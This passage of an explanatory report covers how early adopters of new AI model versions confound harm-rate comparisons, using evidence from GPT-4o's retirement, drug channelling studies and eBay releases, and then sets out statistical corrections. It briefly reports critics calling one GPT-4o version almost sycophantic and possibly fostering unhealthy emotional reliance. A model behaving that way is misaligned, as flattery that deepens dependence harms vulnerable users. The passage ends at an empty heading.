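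*State of AI* (2026) grouped OpenRouter users by the month in which they first tried a model. About 40% of those who started on Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, the month of its release, were still using it five months later, and the figure was similar for those who started on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Both groups were substantially more likely to stay than later arrivals. The researchers suggest that the first users had difficult tasks that earlier models couldn't do. Later arrivals may also have left sooner because newer rivals were already available. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no early group with similarly high retention, so a team can't assume that one release will attract the same kind of early user as another.

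Many people who try a model don't keep using it. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, followed OpenRouter accounts for 12 weeks after they first used a model. Among experienced accounts, 47.2% used it again, compared with 39.8% of other accounts. These first uses could come long after a release, so the figures don't show whether experienced accounts switch sooner. They suggest that a new model's first logs contain many one-time users, and that experienced users will make up a larger share of its later traffic.

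Developers often switch only when they have to. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 3,933 changes that open-source projects made in response to a model's retirement, so their timing depended largely on the provider's retirement date. Among the 2,236 changes that named the new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, and most of the rest stayed with the same company, typically on its recommended successor. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions in use side by side, and suggests that an app's developers may keep a model because they have already tested it and tuned their prompts for it.

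ChatGPT users can move much faster because OpenAI changes the default for them. By late January 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that the vast majority of usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, released the month before. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, about four months after releasing it.

### The people who stayed with GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and withdrew it again on 13 February 2026. Shortly before the final withdrawal, OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

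That 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and OpenAI didn't say whether it meant daily, weekly or all users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the percentage also understates how popular it was among people who could choose it. If one user in 20 had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

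OpenAI said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that people valued how it interacted with them and the relationship they had built with it. People who post for a campaign are probably more attached than the average user who stayed with GPT-4o. Still, a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in January 2026 would have compared a small group of paying users, some deeply attached to their model, with almost everyone else.

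The logs could also be misleading. Wu notes that OpenAI routed sensitive conversations to a different model even when people had selected GPT-4o, so some of their most sensitive exchanges may appear in that model's logs.

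## Do people who switch first misuse AI more, or suffer more harm from it?

Nobody seems to have published a harm rate for AI users broken down by how soon they moved to a new version. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates varied over the life of a single model, but they didn't separate early switchers from late ones. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress don't separate them either, nor does the rise in potential harm that Sharma and colleagues measured at Anthropic. Indirect evidence suggests early switchers are probably less prone than average to emotional harm. They may misuse AI more than average, but the case for that is weak.

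### What each hypothesis predicts

Early switchers could plausibly differ from other users in three ways. People who probe or abuse chatbots may seek out the newest model because nobody has yet found out what it will and won't do. Early users may be mostly programmers and other professionals, who seldom turn to a chatbot for comfort. And people who have grown attached to an old model may put off switching, so average emotional reliance rises among its remaining users as others leave. Emotional reliance here means depending on a chatbot for support or validation in a way that may crowd out other people.

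Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern in the weekly logs. The table assumes that the new version makes no difference to anybody's harm rate.

| Hypothesis | New version's rate | Old version's rate | When the company withdraws the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People who test limits switch first** (misuse) | Starts high, then falls | Falls | Little further change |
| **Professionals switch first** (harm from personal and emotional use) | Starts low, then rises | Rises | New version's rate rises slightly |
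| **Attached users stay behind** (emotional reliance) | Starts low and stays low | Rises steeply | New version's rate jumps |

If the same people keep using the service in the same way, the misuse rate across all traffic stays flat in all three cases, because users are only moving between versions. So if a team sees misuse on the new version halve over a month while the overall rate doesn't move, the likely reason is a change in who was using the new version.

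If the misuse rate falls both on the new version and overall, this check doesn't show whether the model or its users changed. Ordinary users might spend release week testing the new model and then lose interest. Misuse on the new version would then start high and fall, as the first hypothesis predicts, but the overall rate would also rise and then fall. A safety patch could also lower both rates.

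### Do people who misuse AI switch first?

Some people use chatbots to see what they can do. When Williams and colleagues ran an automated detector on ordinary GPT-5.2 conversations, it wrongly flagged 5.4% of them as formal evaluations of the model. They noticed that these conversations largely involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments. But testing a model isn't the same as misusing it, and the figure doesn't show whether such testing is more common just after a release.

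People who switch first may instead misuse AI less. Someone who misuses a chatbot wants a model that complies, and if the old one does, they have little reason to leave it. Misuse on the new version would then start low and rise when the company withdrew the old one. This is especially plausible for developers, who can often keep using a particular model for months. But a person who opens a new account after a ban will usually start on the current default model, so some misusers may move to the new version early.

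Whether early switchers misuse AI more may depend on a very small number of people. Suppose the old and new versions are equally safe, and 200 of a service's million equally active users send half of all harmful requests. In the first week, 10% of the other users switch to the new version. If 100 of the 200 abusive users switch too, the new version gets 10% of the traffic but 30% of the harmful requests, and its misuse rate is nearly four times the old version's. If none of the 200 switch, its misuse rate is less than half the old version's.

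Bans complicate the comparison further. If the company banned all 200 accounts in week two, misuse across the service would halve, and someone reading a chart of weekly totals might attribute the drop to the new version.

AI companies publish reports about accounts they have banned, but the number of bans doesn't show how concentrated misuse is. To show that, a company would need to report what share of harmful requests came from those accounts. To test whether abusive users switch first, it would also need to report which version each account used and when it started using that version. This hypothesis has the least evidence of the three.

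### Are early users less likely to suffer emotional harm?

Anthropic found that long-standing Claude users have fewer personal conversations than new ones, which gives some support to the idea that professionals switch first. Who switches first also depends on the type of model. On Claude.ai, people used Opus for 34% of tasks typical of software developers but only 12% of those typical of tutors, so the first users of a new Opus model would probably include many programmers.

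The difference between long-standing and new users is too small to cause a large error by itself. Suppose every personal conversation had the 8% rate of potential harm that Sharma and colleagues found for relationships and lifestyle, and every other conversation had a 1% rate. A version used only by people who had signed up a year earlier, with 38% personal conversations, would have a rate of 3.7%, and one used only by the newest users, with 44%, would have a rate of 4.1%. The first version would look about 10% safer even if the two were equally safe. Early switchers would have to differ from other users much more than this to hide a large increase in harm.

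Heavy use may push the error the other way. The main evidence comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers first used automated graders to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and seeking support. They compared a random sample of users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, with "power users", who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

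Power users showed every emotional cue more often, and some more than twice as often. Even among them, a few people accounted for much of the emotional use. A closer analysis covered about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most cues, the typical person showed the cue in fewer than 1% of conversations or never, while a small number showed it in more than half.

The second part of the project was a randomised trial. The researchers asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. Each person was randomly assigned to text or one of two voice personalities, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), covers more than 300,000 messages. The people who used ChatGPT most became more emotionally dependent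 on it, reported more problematic use and socialised less.

The trial doesn't prove that heavy use caused these changes, because the researchers didn't randomise how much people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. People who were already struggling may have chosen to use it more. Early-adopter confounding can arise either way. If heavy users are more dependent and also switch first, as heavy users of phone apps tend to, the new version will start with unusually many dependent users.

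The effect of heavy use therefore depends on what heavy users do with the chatbot. A programmer who sends 50 messages a day about code and a lonely person who talks to the chatbot every evening may both open a new version on its first day. If most heavy users are programmers, the rate of emotional harm will start low, but it could start high on a service that people mainly use for companionship.

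Phang and colleagues made a comparison that comes close to a direct test. In about 400,000 conversations from October and November 2024, emotional cues were slightly less common in Advanced Voice Mode than in the older Standard Voice Mode. The researchers suggest that people may not yet have been used to the newer mode. The result fits the prediction that emotional use starts low on a new version, but some of the graders assess the chatbot's replies, so the difference may instead reflect how the newer model behaved. The comparison also covers only one period, so it can't show whether the rate rose later.

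The researchers also followed power users over about three months. Emotional cues held steady or declined for most of them and increased for a small group. If other users are similarly stable, a rapid change in one version's rate is more likely to come from a change in who uses it than from individual users changing their behaviour. But users who are stable in an ordinary period might still behave unusually for a short time in release week.

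### People who stay with an old model

The reaction to losing GPT-4o is the clearest evidence that emotional attachment affects who switches. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the campaign to keep it in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion or a source of support. One user, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and about 6% did both.

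Wu found a similar pattern over eight months. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who treated GPT-4o as a companion or substitute therapist and found its successors "cold". In Phang and colleagues' survey, power users also reported slightly more distress than other users when the model's voice or personality changed, which would give them a reason to delay switching.

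The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270. People writing for an audience may also exaggerate their feelings. The studies show that some people wanted to keep GPT-4o for emotional reasons, but they don't show how many of its remaining users felt that way or whether the attachment harmed them.

Even a small group of users attached to the old version can greatly raise its rate of emotional reliance if they stay on it. Suppose 1% of a service's users are strongly attached and show emotional reliance in 20% of their conversations on any version, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. All users are equally active, so the overall rate before the release is about 0.4%. Once 99% of the other users have switched and all the attached users have stayed, the rate is about 10% on the old version and 0.2% on the new one. Nobody's reliance has changed, but the new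 version appears to have halved the rate since before the release, and to have cut it by 98% compared with the old version in the same week. When the company withdraws the old version, the attached users move to the new one and its rate doubles to 0.4%.

The old model may have caused some of the reliance. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that critics had called one version of GPT-4o almost sycophantic. According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If GPT-4o made some people more reliant, those people may also have been the most likely to stay with it. The higher rate among its remaining users would then reflect both the model's influence and the departure of other users, and logs from the final months alone wouldn't be enough to separate the two.

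The company's decisions also affect who uses a new model and when. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it initially removed GPT-4o, so many attached users had to use GPT-5 or leave ChatGPT. Once OpenAI restored GPT-4o, paying subscribers could return to it. Reliance on GPT-5 could therefore have started high and fallen as they did, the opposite of what would have happened if attached users had been able to keep GPT-4o from the start. The pattern may also differ between releases, because a warmer successor might persuade more attached users to switch. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o led it to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

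### New painkillers and stomach bleeding

In a well-documented case from medicine, the first users of a safer product were at higher risk of harm. Doctors may give a new drug mainly to patients who are more likely to have complications, which researchers call channelling. This happened with COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers designed to cause fewer ulcers and less stomach bleeding than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen.

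*Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Moride, Ducruet and colleagues, 2005) examines who received each type of drug in Quebec in 2000, soon after the province's public drug plan began covering COX-2 inhibitors. After accounting for other differences, people aged 75 or over had 4.2 times the odds of people under 55 of receiving a COX-2 inhibitor rather than an older drug. People who had previously taken medicine to protect their stomachs had 1.6 times the odds of people who hadn't.

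van Staa, Leufkens and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of Cost Effectiveness Using Data from Randomized Trials*, compared stomach problems among more than a million UK patients. The next table gives hospital admissions for ulcers, bleeding and related conditions per 1,000 person-years, where one person-year is one person taking the drug for a year.

| Patient's major risk factors | Older painkillers | COX-2 drugs | Difference |
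|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.2 | 9% higher |
| One | 2.9 | 3.3 | 14% higher |
| Two or more | 7.7 | 8.6 | 12% higher |
| **All patients** | 3.8 | 5.3 | 39% higher |

The raw comparison makes COX-2 drugs look 39% more harmful, yet a pooled analysis of randomised trials found that they cut symptomatic ulcers by 51%. If the drugs cut these patients' admissions by the same proportion, the COX-2 group would have had about 10.8 admissions per 1,000 person-years on the older drugs. In the error formula, the drugs' effect would then be −5.5 and the confounding +7.0, which add up to the observed increase of 1.5. The true effect, and therefore the confounding, may have been smaller, because the trials tested long-term daily use and many ordinary patients took the drugs only occasionally.

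Comparing patients with the same number of risk factors reduces the gap to between 9% and 14%, but COX-2 drugs still look worse in every group. Counting risk factors is a crude way to match patients, since two people with the same number can differ in age or in how badly their stomachs have bled before.

In the family doctors' records from the same study, a long-term decline in stomach events hid the difference between patients on the older drugs and those on COX-2 drugs. Overall, there were 6.0 stomach events per 1,000 person-years on the older drugs and 5.9 on COX-2 drugs, so the two looked about equally safe. But the figures for the older drugs go back to 1990, when stomach events were much more common. In 2002–2005 the rates were 3.7 and 5.7, which made COX-2 drugs look 54% worse.

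More detailed adjustment can change the result completely. In *Channelling bias and the incidence of gastrointestinal haemorrhage*, MacDonald, Morant and colleagues used the same UK database of family doctors' records, but only up to January 2001. They adjusted for factors including arthritis, earlier stomach problems and previous use of painkillers. After adjustment, the risk of a hospital stay for stomach or intestinal bleeding was 64% lower on COX-2 drugs than on the older ones. However, few patients had taken the new drugs, so the data were consistent with a reduction anywhere from 3% to 86%. Several of the researchers had financial ties to companies that sold a COX-2 drug.

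They also studied meloxicam, another newer painkiller. Trials suggested it was gentler on the stomach than most older drugs, but the UK's side-effect reporting scheme had received many reports of stomach complications in patients taking it. Doctors had tended to give it to higher-risk patients too. Complaints about a new chatbot could mislead a safety team in the same way if the chatbot's first users were unusually likely to have problems.

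Later evidence supports the idea that at least one COX-2 drug was easier on the stomach. *Nonsteroidal Anti‐Inflammatory Drugs and Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* found no clear increase in bleeding with celecoxib, while ibuprofen more than doubled the odds. But evidence that COX-2 drugs could harm the heart later changed how doctors used them.

Existing users can also make an old product look safer than it is. Moride and colleagues describe a "depletion of susceptibles", in which people who react badly to a drug stop taking it, so those who still take it are the ones who tolerate it well. Similarly, people who have bad experiences with a chatbot may stop using it, so the remaining users of an old version could experience less harm than new users of the same version would.

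The comparison with chatbots is loose, because doctors chose COX-2 drugs partly to protect high-risk patients, while most chatbot users don't choose a model for its safety. OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations is a closer match, because it sends the riskiest ones to the model OpenAI considers better at handling them.

### Which way the error probably runs

The direction of early-adopter confounding probably differs by type of harm, though this is only an inference. The evidence is strongest for emotional reliance, where a new version will probably look safer than it is as long as attached users can keep using the old one. Other harms from personal use will probably also look lower at first if most early users are professionals, though heavy users could reverse this. For misuse, the new version is somewhat more likely to look worse than it is, but a few abusive users who prefer the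 old model could change the result.

A company could test these predictions with its own logs. It would compare harm rates on the old version, in the month before a release, between people who later switched in the first week and people who switched a month later. Any difference would have existed before either group used the new model.

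## Can user records and earlier releases correct the comparison?

A company can remove some early-adopter confounding by comparing people who switched with people who stayed on the old version but had similar histories. How much it removes depends on how well its records capture why people switch and why they come to harm. If the company has released many versions, it can also use the earlier releases to learn how early adopters usually behave.

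### Regression, matching and weighting

Regression fits a formula that predicts each user's harm rate from their version and their records. A simple one is:

harm rate = *a* + *b* × (1 on the new version, 0 on the old) + *c* × (past harm flags) + *d* × (past activity)

Software finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that fit the logs best, and *b* is the estimated version effect. This formula assumes that every extra flag raises the harm rate by the same amount. If the tenth flag raises it far more than the first, and most people with ten flags switch early, *b* will include part of the difference between users.

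Matching compares each switcher with one or more stayers who have the same records. This works well for a few items, such as country and payment plan, but with 50 items almost nobody has an exact match. Analysts therefore often match on the propensity score, the estimated chance that a person switches, given their record. *Causal inference from observational data* (Bojinov, Tu and colleagues, 2019), a guide for data scientists based on work at LinkedIn, explains why this one number can be enough. If two people were equally likely to switch and only one did, comparing them is like comparing two people in a randomised experiment, as long as the records cover everything relevant.

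Weighting keeps all the users but counts some more than others. To estimate the effect on switchers, the team gives each stayer a weight of *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the propensity score. In the invented example with two groups, 60% of group A and 10% of group B switched in week one, so stayers from group A get a weight of 1.5 and those from group B a weight of 0.11. The weighted stayers have 48.5 harmful events per 100,000 messages, which is the rate the switchers would have had on the old version. The switchers' rate on the new version is 33.9, so the estimated reduction is 30%, which is correct.

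To estimate the effect on all users, the team instead gives each switcher a weight of 1/*e*, so a switcher from group B counts ten times. Someone who switched despite a 1% chance of switching would count 100 times, so the result can again depend on very few events. "Doubly robust" methods combine weighting with regression and work if either the model of switching or the model of harm is right.

### The two conditions

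All these methods need two conditions to hold. The first, which the company can't prove from its logs, is that no unrecorded cause affects both switching and harm. For example, people who read forums about bypassing a chatbot's safeguards may hear about new models sooner and also misuse them more. If the company has no record of this interest, or of anything closely related to it, no statistical method can remove the resulting error.

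The second condition, which statisticians call overlap, is that each kind of user appears on both versions. Formally, every user's propensity score must be above 0 and below 1. If a company gives a new model only to subscribers, free users can't switch, and the logs can't show how the new model would affect them. If it moves every account on the same day, no stayers are left for comparison. A team that wants only the effect on switchers only needs to find comparable stayers for them.

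Update delays that have nothing to do with the user can help correct the comparison. Someone whose phone had no Wi-Fi on release night may be just like the people who updated that night. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in the LinkedIn patent application *Model Validation And Bias Removal In Quasi-experimental Testing Of Mobile Applications*, suggest removing such likely adopters from the comparison group because their status is still unsettled, but removing them discards some of the best comparisons available.

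### Which records help most

The most useful record is usually past behaviour of the same kind as the outcome. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) tested this in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, using Facebook data on whether seeing a friend share a link makes people share it too. Facebook had hidden some of these posts at random, so the researchers knew the true effect. They then tried to recover it from non-experimental data using different sets of user records.

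| Records used | How many times likelier people were to share a link after seeing a friend share it |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | About 22 |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All of these, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 |
| **Randomised experiment** | 6.8 |

Adjusting for past sharing from the same website removed about 91% of the error, while adjusting for demographics and general activity removed much less. For a safety team, the equivalent record is a user's past flags for the same kind of harm. A history of malware requests, for example, is little help in judging whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

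Frequent users tend to update sooner and have more chances to come to harm, so a team should record how often people used the chatbot before the release and what they used it for.

Eckles and Bakshy warn that past behaviour is less helpful when the behaviour is rare or new, and serious harm is usually rare. Suppose 0.076% of conversations have a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the rate that Sharma and colleagues found at Anthropic. Someone with 20 conversations a month and an average risk has about a 1.5% chance of getting a correct flag that month. Someone with ten times the average risk has a 14% chance, so 86% of these high-risk users would have no correct flag to distinguish them from other users. Records of more common warning signs, such as requests that the old model refused or conversations about personal crises, could help, but not for people who join in release week,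 because they have no history.

The team should use only records from before the release, for stayers as well as switchers. Suppose a new version keeps people talking for 30 messages instead of 10, and this triples the number of harmful events per conversation. If the team compares only conversations of equal length, it may find no difference between the versions, because that comparison excludes the harm the new version caused by making conversations longer.

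### How well adjustment works when the answer is known

A Windows release provides a close test of these methods. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new feature for a random 2.6% of about 435,000 computers. In a similar set of about 445,000, users could turn it on themselves, and 4.5% had done so. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, used the second set to estimate the feature's effects and compared their estimates with the results of the randomized experiment. People who had opted in used their computers more often and more intensively than those who hadn't.

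The researchers looked at two measures of computer performance, the details of which Microsoft keeps secret. Five methods, including regression, matching and weighting, agreed with the experiment to within the margin of error on a general measure, but none did on the measure the feature was designed to change. The best estimate there was that the feature made the outcome 54% less likely, when the true figure was 43%. That estimate was hardly better than an unadjusted comparison.

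Young and Dillon think the data was probably missing a record. It contained Microsoft's standard facts about users and devices, but no earlier measurements of either outcome. Among computers with the feature, these facts predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing. A safety team could easily have the same problem, because harm is often the outcome a new version is meant to change, and ordinary account records may predict it poorly.

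With badly tuned machine-learning models, the estimates for the general measure were as far off as the raw comparison. The researchers also had to drop 32% of the computers in the opt-in data, mostly ones whose owners were very unlikely to turn the feature on. A chatbot company that did the same might drop the people most attached to the old version, and its estimate wouldn't apply to them.

Even very detailed user records can be inadequate. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used randomised experiments for 663 Facebook advertising campaigns and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including recent responses to the same advertiser. In the experiments, the median campaign increased early steps such as page views by 29% and final steps such as purchases by 5%. The better of the two methods that adjusted for user records gave medians of 83% and 24%.

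The researchers describe this as more of a data problem than a modelling problem. Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an advert, and the outcome depends on details Facebook typically doesn't keep. Past behaviour is good evidence of someone's lasting tastes but weaker evidence of why they saw a particular advert at a particular moment. OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations poses the same problem. To adjust for it, analysts would need to know how the routing system assessed each message, and a summary of the user's past behaviour wouldn't be enough.

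### Testing for leftover error

A team usually has no experiment to check its estimate against, but it can test its method on a case where the true effect is zero. Bojinov and colleagues recommend using an outcome from before the switch. If users who later switched already had a different harm rate from the others in an earlier month, even after adjustment, the method hasn't made the groups comparable. The team has to leave that month's harm data out of the adjustment. Otherwise it would be matching users on the same outcome it uses for the test, and the groups' rates would be equal because of the matching.

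Xu and colleagues also propose checking the method by running it on a minor app release that changes almost nothing. Any effect it finds is probably bias, and a team can subtract it from the estimate for the next major release. This assumes that both releases attract the same kinds of early adopter, but a bug fix and a much more capable chatbot probably attract different ones. A team also can't easily be sure that a minor update to an AI model is harmless, as OpenAI found with o4-mini.

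Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. It can be misleading if the team only considers whether the effect might be zero. In the Windows study, an unrecorded cause would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both opting in and the targeted outcome to bring the targeted estimate to zero. For the general measure, 1.3% would have been enough. Yet only the targeted estimate was wrong. The targeted effect was so large that even a substantial error left the estimate far from zero. A team that estimates a 30% reduction in harm should therefore also work out how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be for the true reduction to be 10%.

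### Recalculating the score as a rollout proceeds

People who switch in week one may have different reasons from those who switch in week four, so a single propensity score for the whole rollout can be wrong in both weeks. Drug-safety researchers have the same problem, because doctors change their minds about which patients should get a new drug. *Sequential Cohort Design Applying Propensity Score Matching to Analyze the Comparative Effectiveness*, a study of two cholesterol drugs, describes one solution. Researchers divide the time since a drug's launch into periods, calculate separate propensity scores for each period, and match patients only within the same period. They can also use different records in each period as more become available.

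Dusetzina, Mack and Stürmer (2013), in *Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, tried this with about 20,600 people in Florida who had started taking antipsychotic drugs. In 2001 and 2002, people with high cholesterol or other raised blood fats had 28% higher odds than other patients of starting olanzapine rather than another of these drugs. In late 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that this class of drugs could cause metabolic problems, and medical societies soon named olanzapine as one of the riskiest. By 2004 and 2005 the difference in odds had disappeared.

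Separate scores made the groups more similar than a single score did in 23 of 32 comparisons, but hardly changed the estimated risk of heart disease. The risk on olanzapine was 0.97 times that on the other drugs with a single score, 0.93 times with separate scores, and 0.96 times with no adjustment. The researchers suggest that unrecorded differences between patients may explain why the adjustment had so little effect.

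A chatbot company could do the same by week, comparing people who switched in week one with similar people who hadn't switched by then, and calculating new scores for week two. This is most useful when the release changes partway through, for example when a model starts as a menu option and later becomes the default.

### eBay's seven releases

eBay couldn't identify what made some of its users early adopters, so von Brzeski and colleagues used the pattern across several releases instead. They followed 10.5 million users of one eBay product for 52 weeks, during which the company released seven new versions, typically 6 to 12 weeks apart. Users upgraded when they chose, and some never did. The outcome was a measure of activity that eBay treats as a sign of satisfaction, though the company didn't disclose the product or the exact measure.

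The researchers wanted to know what would have happened if eBay had released the previous version again under a new number. People would still have upgraded, but they would have got no new features. For the people who upgraded, they calculated:

**causal ratio = predicted activity without the release ÷ actual activity**

A ratio of 0.8 means these users would have been 20% less active without the release. A ratio of 1 means the release had no effect on their activity, and a ratio above 1 means the release reduced it.

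| | Simple before-and-after comparison | Model of all releases together |
|---|---|---|
| Version 9 | 0.824 | 1.004 |
| Version 10 | 0.720 | 1.028 |

The simple comparison used the upgraders' average activity in the six weeks before and after each release. It implies that version 10 made them 39% more active, while the full model implies a slight decrease. The researchers attribute the gap to the early-adopter effect. The simple comparison covers upgraders in both periods, so part of the gap may also be due to people upgrading when they were becoming more active anyway.

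eBay had previously tried ordinary regression on one release at a time. Before adjustment, the ratio was 1.35 for version 5 and 1.32 for version 7. Adjusting for user characteristics brought these down to 1.14 and 1.10. If neither release really had any effect, regression removed between 60% and 70% of the error. Nobody at eBay believed even the adjusted figures, because they were still so large.

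The full model gave each user their own usual level of activity and their own response to each version. It also accounted for the calendar week, the user's activity in the previous four weeks, their longer-term activity across eBay, and whether they were new to the product. Another 14 waiting-time indicators recorded how many weeks had passed since the latest version came out, and applied only to users who had already upgraded to it. These let the model estimate how active people on a brand-new version usually are, whatever the version.

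### Why one release wasn't enough

The researchers first tried to correct for waiting time using only version 9, which came out in week 30 and was the latest version until week 37.

| Weeks of data | Waiting-time indicators | Causal ratio for version 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 24–36 | No | 0.906 |
| 24–36 | Yes | 0.878 |
| 17–36 | Yes | 1.188 |
| 21–36 | Yes | 1.35 |

The estimated effect of version 9 on activity was either a large increase or a large decrease, depending on the choice of weeks. The estimate was unstable because "using version 9" and "using the latest version in its first seven weeks" meant almost the same thing in these data. In the 24–36 window, the two variables had a correlation of 0.984 (1 would mean they always moved together) and differed in fewer than 0.7% of the weekly user records.

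Suppose people on a new version are 30 points more active than usual in its first week. The version might have added all 30 points, or early adoption might have. The version might even have added 60 while early adoption subtracted 30. Data from a single release fit all three explanations equally well, so small quirks in the data determine how a statistical model divides the 30 points between the two effects.

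Comparing several releases makes the explanations easier to tell apart. If people on six earlier versions were each about 30 points more active in the first week, early adoption probably accounts for most of that. If a seventh version's first users are only 20 points more active, that version has probably reduced activity by about 10 points. In the eBay data, using all the releases together cut the correlation from 0.984 to 0.216.

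von Brzeski and colleagues explain this by saying that different people were early each time. That helps, but the correlation would have fallen anyway, because the waiting-time indicators now also covered weeks when people were using other new versions. This matters because other companies have found more consistency. According to Xu and colleagues, LinkedIn's early adopters tended to be early again with later releases.

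Data from several releases can't separate early adoption from an effect that every new version has. If people always explore a new version for a week and then lose interest, the statistical model will count the extra activity as part of the early-adopter pattern. Similarly, if every new chatbot is easy to misuse until its developer fixes the first weaknesses users find, misuse will be high in the first week after each release, and the statistical model will wrongly attribute this to the users.

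### Would eBay's method work for AI harm?

eBay measured activity, which is plentiful. With 52 weeks of data, the model could learn how active each person usually was. Most chatbot users would have no recorded harmful events in a year, so a similar model would know very little about an individual's usual risk. It might still work for more common outcomes, such as refused requests or signs of emotional reliance, or for groups of similar users instead of individuals.

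The eBay study also had no randomised experiment to check its estimates against. The estimates were stable when the researchers changed the details of the model, with ratios for version 9 between 0.984 and 1.024. In five tests on users left out of the fitting, the ratio stayed between 1.001 and 1.009. But stable estimates can still be biased. The main outside evidence was the informal judgement of eBay's experts, who doubted any ratio far from 1 because they had seen many releases without dramatic effects.

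It was reasonable to expect little difference from routine updates to a shopping product, but the same expectation would be risky for AI safety. A team that expects a new model to make little difference might keep adjusting its analysis until the difference disappears, and so miss a real increase in harm. It would be safer to choose the method before looking at the harm rates and to test it on earlier releases.

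The method also assumes that one person's upgrade doesn't affect another person's outcome. eBay's product managers said their product didn't spread from user to user. But a chatbot user who finds a way round the new model's safeguards may post it online for thousands of others to use. Some of the harm among later adopters would then depend on what early adopters discovered.

Most importantly, early adopters have to differ from other users in roughly the same way at each release. At eBay, the decline in average activity as later adopters joined looked similar after every release. AI releases vary more. On OpenRouter, only some new models had first users who stayed for months. A large jump in capability, a price change or a new default model could bring in people who had ignored earlier versions. New drugs show similar variation. Moride and colleagues found that the order in which drugs entered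 Quebec's public plan didn't predict which patients would get them, and that marketing also played a major role.

A company can check this assumption before relying on the method by plotting each earlier version's harm rate against weeks since release, separately for each kind of harm. If the curves have similar shapes, the earlier releases are a reasonable guide to the next one, especially if it is a modest update that reaches users in the same way. If misuse started high after two releases and low after three others, an average of the five would be a poor guide to the sixth.

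## Does following the same users through a staggered release solve it?

Comparing people with themselves before and after they switch removes lasting differences between early and late adopters, but not the effects of events such as a news story or the start of exams. Difference-in-differences also removes much of those effects by subtracting the change over the same weeks among people who hadn't switched yet. The estimate can still be biased if whatever led people to switch when they did also affected their harm rates.

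### Two groups and two weeks

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, begin their guide to the method with two groups and two periods. Suppose early adopters have 40 harmful events per 100,000 messages in week one, when everybody is on the old version, and 36 in week two, after they switch. Late adopters are still on the old version in week two and have 20 in both weeks. Comparing the two versions in week two makes the new one look 80% worse. Difference-in-differences compares the changes instead:

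(36 − 40) − (20 − 20) = −4

If a news story had raised both groups' rates by 5 in week two, early adopters would have gone from 40 to 41 and late adopters from 20 to 25. The result would still be 1 − 5 = −4, whereas a before-and-after comparison of early adopters alone would have shown a rise of 1.

The method works if each group's rate is the sum of its own usual level, a weekly level that both groups share and, after the switch, the version effect. Call the usual levels *A* and *B*:

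early adopters' change = (*A* + week two + version effect) − (*A* + week one)

late adopters' change = (*B* + week two) − (*B* + week one)

*A* and *B* cancel within each line. Subtracting the late adopters' change from the early adopters' change then cancels the weekly levels and leaves only the version effect. The team doesn't need to know why early adopters have a higher rate, or have data that would explain it. In the earlier example with 100,000 users, the switchers' rate fell from 48.5 to 33.9 while the stayers' rate remained at 19.9. Difference-in-differences gives about −14.5, the true effect on the switchers, even if the team can't tell group A from group B.

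This is the effect on people who switched, which may differ from the effect on everyone. The estimate also depends on two assumptions. Parallel trends means that, without the switch, both groups' harm rates would have changed by the same amount. No anticipation means that the new version didn't affect anyone's behaviour before they switched. If early adopters read about a coming model and save their riskiest requests for it, their rate in week one will be unusually low and the new version will look worse than it is. Baker and colleagues address this by measuring the effect from the announcement instead of the release.

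### Why the standard regression can fail

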